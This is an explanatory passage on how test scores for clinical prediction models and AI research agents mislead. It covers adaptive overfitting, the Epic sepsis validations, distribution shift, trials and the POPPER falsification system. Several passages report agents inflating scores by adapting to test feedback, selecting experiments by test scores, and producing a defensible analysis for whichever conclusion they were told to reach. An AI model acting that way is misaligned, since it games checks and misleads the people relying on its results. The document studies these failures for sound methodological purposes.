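None of these is decisive alone. For instance, later challenges may be harder, and a popular method may appear in the code because it is a good one. A model that can't recite the test data may still have trained on it. In *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a coding model on a quarter of the tasks in two benchmarks. The model still got one of those tasks wrong. It solved another, but none of the existing detection methods they tried flagged that task as leaked. Their own method, which is based on the model's behaviour, identified both. The surest protection is to test on data newer than the training text, as *CT Open* does.

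### Picking the best of many models

Suppose 100 classifiers predict by flipping a coin. On 100 patients, half of them affected, each scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the 100 is expected to score about 62% by luck alone.

| Independent coin-flip classifiers | Expected best score, 100 patients | Expected best score, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
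| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 56% |

On new patients, every one of these winners would score about 50%. Larger test sets help more than shorter lists of candidates do.

Hoeffding's inequality, which appeared earlier for a single model, can also cover several at once. With *n* test patients and *m* models fixed in advance, there is a 95% chance that every score is within

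ε = √(ln(2*m*/0.05) / 2*n*)

of the model's true accuracy. For 1,000 patients, ε is 4.3 points for one model and 6.4 points for the worst of 100. The increase is small because the formula only has to divide the 5% risk among the 100 models, leaving each a 0.05% chance of missing by more than ε.

### Changing the model after each score

The figure of 6.4 points applies only to models fixed before any of them is scored, so it doesn't apply to an agent that submits a model, sees its score and revises it.

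Suppose an agent submits 100 coin-flip classifiers to a test set of 1,000 patients and receives only their scores. It keeps each classifier that scored above 50% and reverses the predictions of each that scored below, so that a score of 48% becomes 52%. The classifiers are now right on about 51.3% of the test patients on average. The agent then submits a model that takes a majority vote of all 100. Because the small advantages add up in a vote, this model scores about 60% on the test set. Its true accuracy is still 50%, so the score is about 10 points too high.

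The agent could keep or reverse each classifier, so before the first score came back, the final model could have been any of 2^100 combinations. Setting *m* to 2^100 in the formula gives a limit of 19 points instead of 6.4. The agent learned about patients' outcomes only through the scores.

Real agents start with models that do better than coin flips, and some of their improvements are genuine. But the score can't show how much of a gain is luck.

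Both systems that Luo and colleagues examined use test scores when deciding which of their experiments to develop or report. The researchers gave each system five experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the swap, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For the other system, Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

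### How much repeated use has inflated scores

Studies of large public benchmarks have found less inflation than the coin-flip example might suggest. During a competition, Kaggle shows a public leaderboard calculated from part of the test data. A private leaderboard, calculated from the rest, decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial inflation, even though entrants could submit many times.

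Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, which would be unlikely if their lead had come from luck. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

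Reuse probably did little harm there because the test sets were large and the competing models made many of the same mistakes, so 100 entries behaved like far fewer independent ones. Biomedical test sets are often much smaller. With 148 patients, as in the preterm-birth competition, and half of them affected, we would expect the best of 100 coin-flip classifiers to score about 60%.

*Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* (Ma and Ji, 2025) describes a classroom experiment at Duke University that shows how hard it can be to tell whether reuse affected a score. Thirty-three graduate students worked on six Kaggle tasks, such as predicting obesity risk and the outcome of liver cirrhosis. They could instruct OpenAI's o1 or o3 in plain language but couldn't write code. About 95% of their scripts produced a valid entry, and most entries ranked between the 25th and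 75th percentile of human competitors. On six harder tasks involving images, brain signals and molecules, o3 beat only about 20% of the competitors.

The best strategy was self-refinement, which means asking the model to improve its answer without telling it how. In a follow-up, Ma and Ji sent three other models the same request after every first answer: "The performance is not good enough. Further improve your answer." The second version scored higher in nearly 90% of cases, and its rank rose by 11.5 percentile points on average. They sent the request regardless of the first score, so selection on the test set can't explain this gain.

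The students' own results are less certain. They could hand in any version from their chat, and Kaggle scores late entries to closed competitions, so a student could have submitted several versions to Kaggle and handed in the one with the best score. The course rules didn't forbid this, and Ma and Ji don't report whether anyone did it.

They also give the ranks on "the Kaggle leaderboard" without specifying which one. If it was the public one, the human competitors could have tuned their entries to the same cases, so the students' ranks may be too low. The private leaderboard would give a fairer comparison if the students hadn't used its scores to choose their entries. Small differences in score also move an entry many places, because the best competitors' scores are close together.

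Ma and Ji reduced the risk of contamination by choosing competitions from October 2023 or later, because the training data of o1 and o3 ended that month. The training data therefore probably didn't include winning solutions, but it may have included the datasets from which the mushroom and abalone (a shellfish) tasks derive, which have been public for decades.

### Keeping a test set usable

The simplest remedy is a sealed final test set, on which someone outside the team scores the model once. An agent can still revise the model any number of times on the training data, because the sealed score doesn't influence any decision. However, the team can't use the patients in that set for training, and it needs new patients for testing if it changes the model after seeing the score.

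The plan can also be sealed. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research that can record the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success before anything runs. A digital fingerprint of this record reveals any later change. People still have to read the results. In one study, an agent counted every statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, including effects opposite to the predicted direction. The automated review missed the error, but a human reviewer found it.

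If a team needs feedback along the way, the organiser can limit the number of submissions and how much each answer reveals. Suppose an agent gets five submissions and learns after each one only whether the model reached a set score. Its first model is fixed, its second can be either of two, its third any of four, and so on, for a total of 31 possible models. With 1,000 patients, the formula gives a limit of 6.0 points, even though the agent revises its model after every answer. With exact scores, many more models are possible and the limit is much weaker.

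*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to answer many more questions with the same held-out data. The analyst can use that data only through a program, which compares each model's training score with its held-out score. If the two differ by less than a threshold, for example 4 points, the program returns the training score. The analyst could have calculated that score without the held-out data, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the held-out patients. If the gap is larger, the program returns the held-out score with a small random amount added. The threshold also varies slightly at random, so the analyst can't work out the exact gap.

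This method would show that the majority vote of coin flips does no better than chance. The agent would see mostly training scores, so it would keep or reverse each classifier according to how well it happened to score on the training data. The vote would then score about 60% on the training data and about 50% on the held-out data, and the program would return a figure near 50%.

In exchange, the analyst accepts less exact answers, and only a limited number of them can use the held-out score before the set needs replacing. The method also needs a lot of data. On 148 patients, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so models that hadn't overfitted would cross a 4-point threshold about one time in three. The analyst would soon reach the limit, so a single sealed score is the better use of so few patients.

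## What a sound test score does not show

If a hospital scores a preterm-birth model once on a sealed set of its own patients, and nothing has leaked, the score is a fair estimate of how well the model does on women like those in the test set. The score does not show that the model will work in another city or in five years, that patients will do better if doctors use it, or that the bacteria it measures cause early delivery.

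### Other hospitals and later years

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients a model was tested on and those it is used on. Its effect depends on what has changed.

| What changes | What can stay the same | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of patients, for instance more young and healthy women | The risk for each type of patient | AUROC, which rises or falls with how easy the patients are to rank |
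| How common the outcome is | Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC | The predicted risks and the share of alarms that are true |
| The link between the measurements and the outcome | Nothing is guaranteed | Possibly every measure |

New equipment can suddenly change the link. If a laboratory switches to a kit that extracts one bacterium's DNA more efficiently, every sample will seem to contain more of that bacterium, and the model's risk estimate for every woman will change for no medical reason. Differences in record-keeping can have the same effect, since two hospitals may use different codes for the same diagnosis. If doctors start treating women who show a warning sign, and the treatment works, the sign will also predict early delivery less well than it did in the training data.

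A model can also learn signs of a hospital's habits instead of signs of disease. Suppose nurses X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A pneumonia-detection model could score well by recognising that machine's images. A held-out test at the same hospital won't expose this, because the test images follow the same pattern. A tester who suspects this problem can score the model on the portable images alone and see whether its AUROC drops towards 0.5.

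External validation, which tests the unchanged model on data from another place, period or population, can reveal all of these problems. But a good result at one new hospital is direct evidence only about that hospital.

### How prevalence changes what an alarm means

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. One hospital uses it on a ward where 20% of patients have the condition. Another uses it to screen everyone who arrives, and 2% of them have the condition.

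| Of 1,000 patients | 20% affected | 2% affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected and flagged | 170 | 17 |
| Affected but missed | 30 | 3 |
| Unaffected but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Unaffected and not flagged | 720 | 882 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 68% | 14.8% |

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, but in the second about six in seven alarms are false. Accepted outputs are less trustworthy on hard tasks for the same reason. For 68% of alarms in the second hospital to be true, the model would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

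The predicted risks will also be too high there. If only prevalence has changed, multiplying the predicted odds by the new odds of the condition and dividing by the old odds corrects them. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1:1. In the second hospital these become (2/98)/(20/80), or about 0.08, which is a risk of 7.5%. The correction fails if affected patients also look different, for instance because screening finds milder cases.

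### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

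Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Many of the sepsis patients it flagged were already getting antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have helped only a few. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

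Part of the disagreement with Epic came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Another likely cause is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which reveal a doctor's suspicion of infection much as the blood-pressure drugs in the earlier example revealed the diagnosis. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

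Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using it, with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They collected the scores in real time, just after each health system started using the model, and set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

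| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But its performance still depends heavily on the hospital. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a larger share of alarms was true in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If the model separated patients as well in Oregon as at MetroHealth, about half of its alarms in Oregon would be true. The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

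The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

When a model is already in use, its alerts can also affect the outcomes it is tested against. The study's definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. A false alarm could therefore help create a recorded case of sepsis and be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version came in, which makes a large effect less likely. The hospitals had previously used alerts from the old version.

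### How far scores fall across many models

Many models do worse elsewhere, as Epic's first model did. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had supplied no training data. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower there than in the internal test. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of these studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

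Distribution shift may not explain the whole drop. If a study compared several algorithms, the review recorded the one with the best internal result, so part of the drop is probably due to selecting results that were high by chance. The average drop also can't be used as a standard correction for other models' scores. Two public American datasets appeared in 83.3% of the externally validated studies, so the review contains much less evidence about hospitals elsewhere.

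The result of an external test can also depend on who runs it. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery*, a review of models that predict bleeding during operations, describes a model with an AUROC of 0.85 in internal testing and 0.80 in its developers' external test. When a different team tested it in several countries, its AUROC was 0.63.

Two scores are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*, which covers 91 studies of sepsis models, found a median AUROC of 0.886 for predictions six hours before sepsis began, but 0.783 when the test covered the full period of monitoring. At Michigan, the second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.82 when each visit counted once, but 0.75 when every score counted separately and the model had to predict whether sepsis would begin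 in the next four hours. Before comparing a developer's figure with its own, a hospital should check that both use the same definition of the disease, unit of analysis and time window.

Regulators ask for evidence before and after release, but they leave much of this local checking to hospitals. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to complete a clinical evaluation before it sells medical software, then to collect data on how the software performs in use and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device, so that the manufacturer can update a model within that plan without a new application. Neither rule requires a hospital to test the model on its own patients before switching it on, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly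 skip this step.

A hospital can do the test by running the model silently for a few months, scoring current patients without showing doctors the results. That way, alerts can't change the recorded outcomes. The hospital can then set its own threshold and work out how many alarms its staff would have to handle. It should repeat the test after a change in laboratory equipment, record-keeping or treatment, because the earlier result describes patients from before the change.

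### When an accurate prediction changes nothing

A prediction helps a patient only if someone sees it, does something they would not otherwise have done, and does it early enough to make a difference. AUROC measures none of this. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors have it with similar patients whose doctors don't, and random assignment is the most reliable way to make the two groups similar.

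*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) reports such a trial, called LungIMPACT, in the English health service. The AI tool checks chest X-rays requested by family doctors for signs of lung cancer and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. It was already an approved medical device, and earlier tests had shown high sensitivity and specificity, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. The researchers randomly chose the days on which the tool reordered the queue, and analysed 93,326 X-rays.

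| Median time | With AI priority | Without |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| X-ray to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Radiologists' reports came sooner, but patients did not have CT scans any sooner. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis among 558 people with lung cancer could have been due to chance. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* adds that referrals, the start of treatment and the stage of cancer at diagnosis were similar in both groups.

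This is probably because reading the X-ray takes up little of the total wait. Thirteen hours is about 1% of 53 days, so patients would hardly have noticed the saving even if all of it had carried through to the CT scan. The trial left the rest of the pathway as it was, and a hospital that also reserved CT appointments for flagged patients might get a different result. Radiologists had the AI's findings on every day of the trial, so LungIMPACT tested the reordering of the queue and can't show whether the findings themselves help radiologists detect cancer.

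In other cases, doctors may hardly use the prediction. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* describes a trial with 76 kidney transplant patients whose new kidneys were working poorly. For patients in the AI group, the health record displayed a model's estimate of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year, which the researchers hoped would lead to more conversations about what to do next. Over 12 months, 14 of 36 patients in the AI group reported such a conversation, compared with 16 of 40 in the other group. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction, but user feedback suggested that few had made much use of the tool.

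A prediction can also save lives. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI model read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). If it predicted a high risk of death, the responsible doctor received a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a difference of roughly one death for every 140 patients. Patients with high-risk recordings benefited most, as one would expect if the warnings caused the difference. The warning went directly to someone who could act on it, whereas the kidney estimate only appeared in the record.

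If a model does help patients, its measured accuracy may fall. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and the extra care prevents half of those cases. Only 30 of the flagged patients then deteriorate, so the share of true alarms appears to drop from 60% to 30%. A harmful prediction can also raise measured accuracy. If a model predicts that a patient will die and the doctors give up treatment as a result, the death counts as a correct prediction. A hospital that monitors a model after release should therefore track patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

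### Two agents and one survey

Researchers often fit models to data to learn what causes a disease, not only to predict who will get it. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents the same data from a US health survey of 2017–2018. They asked one agent for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose which people to include, how to weight them, which other variables to adjust for, and how to construct the depression measure from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

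| | Told to find a link | Told to find none |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| *p*-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

Each agent delivered what it was asked for. A reader would think the link was well established after seeing only the first analysis, or nonexistent after seeing only the second.

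In the same units, however, the two results conflict less than their *p*-values suggest. The second interval includes −0.045, so that analysis didn't rule out the link the first one found. The link is also tiny, since even a 50 nmol/L difference in vitamin D would go with a difference of less than a quarter of a point on the questionnaire. Fa and Culjak call the set-up a toy experiment. It consists of one pair of runs with instructions to reach a particular answer. It shows that an agent can find a defensible analysis for either answer, but not how often an agent without such instructions would mislead anyone.

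A more systematic approach is a multiverse analysis, which runs all the defensible versions of an analysis and reports how the result depends on the choices made. Chen and colleagues did this for a hypothesis about brain connections in schizophrenia, and 12 of 24 comparisons supported it. Every comparison that used either of two common measures of correlation supported the hypothesis, and none that used either of two other measures of dependence did. Reporting only that half the comparisons supported it would have left out that the result depended entirely on how the researchers measured a connection.

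### Why more survey data can't identify a cause

Suppose everyone had agreed on one analysis in advance, and it found that people with more vitamin D are less often depressed. Vitamin D might protect against depression. Depressed people might spend less time in the sun, which the body needs to make the vitamin. Or something else, such as time spent outdoors, might affect both.

An invented population shows why a held-out test can't decide between these explanations. Half the people spend a lot of time outdoors. Of these, 80% have high vitamin D and 10% are depressed. Of those who stay indoors, 20% have high vitamin D and 30% are depressed. Within each group, vitamin D makes no difference to depression.

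- Among people with high vitamin D, 80% belong to the outdoor group, so the share who are depressed is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.
- Among people with low vitamin D, 20% belong to the outdoor group, so the share is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

A model fitted to half of this population will predict the other half well. Each new sample will show the same 14% and 26%, apart from chance variation. Samples from a population in which vitamin D really did lower the risk from 26% to 14% would show the same rates. The two populations differ only when someone intervenes. If everyone took vitamin pills, 20% would still be depressed in the first population, because the pills wouldn't get anyone outdoors, but the share would fall to 14% in the second.

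If the survey had recorded time outdoors, an analyst could compare people who spent similar amounts of time outside and see the link disappear. But the survey may have left out other common causes. Adjusting for the wrong variable can also hide a real effect, for instance if vitamin D acts on mood through that variable. Fa and Culjak cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's point that causal conclusions depend on assumptions about how the data arose, which the same correlations can't test.

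Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis choices before they see the data, would have stopped either agent from searching for an analysis that gave the desired answer. Replication with new people would show whether the link was a fluke of one survey. But neither can rule out time outdoors as the explanation, because it would produce the same correlation in preregistered studies and replications.

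An experiment can rule it out. If chance decides who gets the pills, the outdoor people will be spread about evenly between the groups. In the invented population, 20% of each group would end up depressed if vitamin D did nothing. If it lowered the risk, the figures would be 14% with pills and 20% without. A trial with about 610 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. One trial can still mislead. Fa and Culjak also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that no isolated experiment is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon.

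Fa and Culjak conclude that an agent's findings in the empirical sciences are hypotheses until experiments confirm them. They contrast this with programming, where every run of the tests can eliminate wrong programs. Analyzing the same survey data another way eliminates much less, and often adds another plausible explanation. Because agents have made analysis so easy, Fa and Culjak want every empirical claim an agent makes to come with a serious attempt to refute it.

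### POPPER and repeated attempts at refutation

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present POPPER, a system they built to automate part of this work. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should test theories by trying to refute them. The user supplies a hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER then tries to refute the null hypothesis that the gene has no such role.

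1. One agent looks at the names and descriptions of the available datasets, but not at the data. It proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, for example that the gene's activity is unrelated to that of other genes in the interleukin-2 system.
2. A language model judges whether this really follows from the null hypothesis, and rejects the proposal if not.
3. A second agent writes and runs the code for a statistical test and reports a *p*-value.
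4. POPPER converts the *p*-value into a number called an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier tests. If the product reaches a set limit, POPPER accepts the user's hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, until it has used up its allowance.

The fourth step is necessary because an agent that keeps testing will eventually find something. If it ran five independent tests and stopped at the first *p*-value below 0.1, it would accept 41% of false hypotheses. The e-value prevents this. For a *p*-value *p*, it is

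*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = ½, this is 0.5/√*p*. A *p*-value of 1 gives 0.5, which halves the evidence so far, and a *p*-value of 0.0001 gives 50. If the null hypothesis is true, the average e-value is at most 1, so the tests work like a series of bets in which the gambler can't expect to gain. A gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 and still accept at most 10% of false hypotheses.

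In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave a *p*-value of 1, the second 0.0088 and the fourth 0.00047, while the third produced no result. The product after the fourth test was 30.78, well above 10. (The formula gives this figure only if the failed third test also counts as a *p*-value of 1.)

The guarantee requires that each tested claim follow from the null hypothesis, that the agent choose each test without having seen the data for it, and that the *p*-values be valid. Huang and colleagues tested the system on published hypotheses from six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate immune proteins. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the datasets, which removes any relationship between the variables.

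| | Published hypotheses | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| The same with Fisher's method of combining *p*-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| True hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER stayed close to its 10% limit and accepted around 60% of the true hypotheses. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who did the interleukin-2 task took almost ten times as long and had similar error rates, though nine people are too few to detect a modest difference. POPPER used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for these results. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Both models are now old, but the result shows that the formula can't protect a user whose agent runs irrelevant tests or calculates the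 *p*-values wrongly. When Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's failures, misread *p*-values were the most common cause, at 35.9%.

The shuffled data also make the test easier than real research. Shuffling leaves the variables unrelated, so the test measures how often POPPER produces a false positive by chance. In real data, two variables can be related because something else affects both. Vitamin D and depression could be correlated this way even if vitamin D has no effect on depression. The null hypothesis of no effect then doesn't imply that they are uncorrelated, and the 10% guarantee no longer applies to a test that assumes it does. The relevance check is supposed to reject such tests, but it was more lenient than human raters, rating 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly implied, compared with their 77%.

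POPPER's tests so far are all analyses of existing databases. Huang and colleagues designed the procedure to also use results from new laboratory experiments, but Fa and Culjak note that nobody has yet used it that way. With only the health survey, it could limit how often it mistakes a chance link between vitamin D and depression for a real one, but it could not run a trial to test whether taking vitamin D affects depression.

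## Why no one check covers every AI task

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to build an alert for acute kidney injury and advise whether to adopt it. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors usually recognise from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The agent writes software that scores every patient's risk each morning and alerts a nurse if the score passes a threshold. It also writes a report recommending adoption. The recommendation depends on four claims, and each needs a different check.

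| Claim | Check that fits | What the check needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software computes the score correctly | A proof, or tests | A complete specification, including units | Whether the score predicts anything |
| The predictions hold for next year's patients | A sealed test on recent patients, then a silent run | Many patients with known outcomes | Changes after the test |
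| The alerts help patients | A randomised trial | Wards or patients that chance can assign | Whether the benefit justifies the cost |
| Adoption is worth the money and the nurses' time | Arithmetic, for part of it | Prices, timings and an agreed way to weigh benefits | How to weigh them |

Much of the last claim can be checked by ordinary accounting. If the alert goes off 6,000 times a year and takes a nurse ten minutes each time, it uses 1,000 hours of nursing time a year. Suppose the trial suggests that the alert would spare 12 patients a year from dialysis, and that spending the same 1,000 hours on preventing falls would prevent 60 falls. Then the alert is the better use of the time only if sparing one patient dialysis matters more than preventing five falls. Hospital records can show how often each happens, but not how to weigh one against the other.

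A health service can set an official scale for weighing length of life against quality of life. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. Anyone can then check an AI agent's calculation against that scale. But people chose the scale, and someone who thinks it undervalues disabled patients will not accept a correct calculation as proof that the agent's advice is right.

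### The argument from missing oracles

A proof requires a complete specification, and a held-out score requires many similar cases with known answers. Showing that an intervention works requires an experiment, or assumptions strong enough to replace one. When none of these is available before someone has to act, none of the three checks can establish that the AI's answer is right.

One-off strategic advice is often hard to check because no one can see what would have happened without it. If a hospital adopts a kidney alert on an AI's advice, its managers will see how that year goes, but not how the same year would have gone without the alert. A bad flu season could hide a benefit, and a new kidney specialist could make a useless alert look helpful.

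People may agree on every fact and still disagree about a contested value judgement. For example, more data on dialysis and falls would not settle how to compare the two.

The value of research may become clear only decades later. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a military use for number theory. Since the 1970s it has been used to encrypt messages, including military ones. Lotz and Wenzel argue that agents can find gaps in the research and rank them by feasibility, but that no predefined criterion can determine how much a question matters to patients or society.

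Medicine has a milder version of the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, discusses agents that predict the outcome of a planned clinical trial. The sponsor wants the prediction before deciding whether to run the trial, when there is no result to check it against. *CT Open* can score such predictions once the results are in, but that is too late for the sponsor's decision.

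The weakest part of the argument is its list of three sources, because expert judgement seems to be a fourth. Experts supply answers that no specification or dataset contains, but their opinions are good evidence only if there is reason to trust them. The best reason is a record of correct past judgements, which again requires repeated cases with known answers. A kidney specialist has such a record for diagnoses, but probably not for choosing which software a hospital should buy.

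A reader can also refute an answer without an oracle to supply the correct one. A reader who finds that the agent multiplied wrongly, or cited a trial that never took place, can reject the report without knowing what the hospital should do. Advice that passes such checks is more credible but can still be wrong.

### Rice's theorem and the held-out guarantee

Some people try to prove mathematically that no one check covers every AI task, usually by citing Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on which results a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

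The proof starts with the assumption that a procedure *D* could always decide whether a program has the property "returns the largest number in every non-empty list".

1. Choose any program *M* and any input *x*.
2. Write a new program *Q*. Given a list, *Q* first runs *M* on *x*, ignores the result, and then returns the largest number in the list.
3. If *M* eventually stops on *x*, *Q* has the property. If *M* runs forever, *Q* never returns anything, so it lacks the property.
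4. *D*'s answer about *Q* would therefore reveal whether *M* stops on *x*. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so *D* can't exist.

The same construction works for any other behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. (If a program that never returns anything has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

But the theorem only rules out a procedure that answers for every program. It's still possible to prove that a particular program is correct, as in the loop-invariant proof for the largest-number function and the proofs by Serbanuta and colleagues' agents for VeriContest. A verifier can avoid the problem by sometimes answering "not proved". It will then reject some correct programs, which the programmer can rewrite in a form that is easier to prove.

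Rice's theorem also assumes that someone has defined the property exactly, as in "returns the largest number." With a definition that exact, the oracle is perfect and the only difficulty is computing the answer. The theorem doesn't apply to "worth the nurses' time," the part of the hospital's question that is hardest to check, because that is not a property of the software's results.

The mathematical guarantee behind held-out tests disappears for a single decision, which might seem to be another proof that no one check covers every task. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the error rate measured on n cases differs from the true rate by more than ε to at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). With one case and ε = 0.5, that limit is 1.21, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1.

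The guarantee depends on the number of cases, not on how hard the decision is, since difficulty doesn't appear in the formula. Preterm birth is very hard to predict, yet scoring a model on 1,000 pregnancies is straightforward. A decision that a hospital makes only once gets no guarantee, even if it is easy. If an agent advised 1,000 hospitals on similar purchases, and each piece of advice could later be scored fairly, the guarantee would apply.

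Neither result proves that some tasks must remain uncheckable. The argument depends on what each field can supply today, which can change. For example, mathematicians couldn't check their proofs by machine until programmers built proof assistants.

### A ranking of checks

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check. A check ranks higher if passing it is stronger evidence that a claim is true, and if it is harder for an AI system to pass with a wrong answer. The last column of the table gives a fault that each check can miss.

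| Tier | Check | Where researchers use it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | The formal statement may not have the intended meaning |
| 2 | Running the output on tests or held-out data | Coding | A right number may come from a wrong mechanism |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | Robotic laboratories | Someone may misinterpret the measurement |
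| 4 | Tracing claims to sources | Literature reviews | A real source may not support the conclusion |
| 5 | A learned or substitute score | Systems that rerun experiments to improve a metric | The score may rise without any real improvement |
| 6 | Expert judgement | People working with AI | The AI's answer may mislead the expert |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or their logs | Teams of agents | The agents may share a mistake |
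| 8 | The model's own judgement | AI judges | The model may favour its own style |

A single output can contain claims on several tiers. In the kidney project, a proof assistant could check that the software converts creatinine units correctly, but only people can judge whether the hospital should use its nurses' time this way. Ding and colleagues warn that weaker claims often gain credibility from appearing beside the best-checked one. For example, the words "formally verified" on a report's cover may make the advice inside look more reliable than it is.

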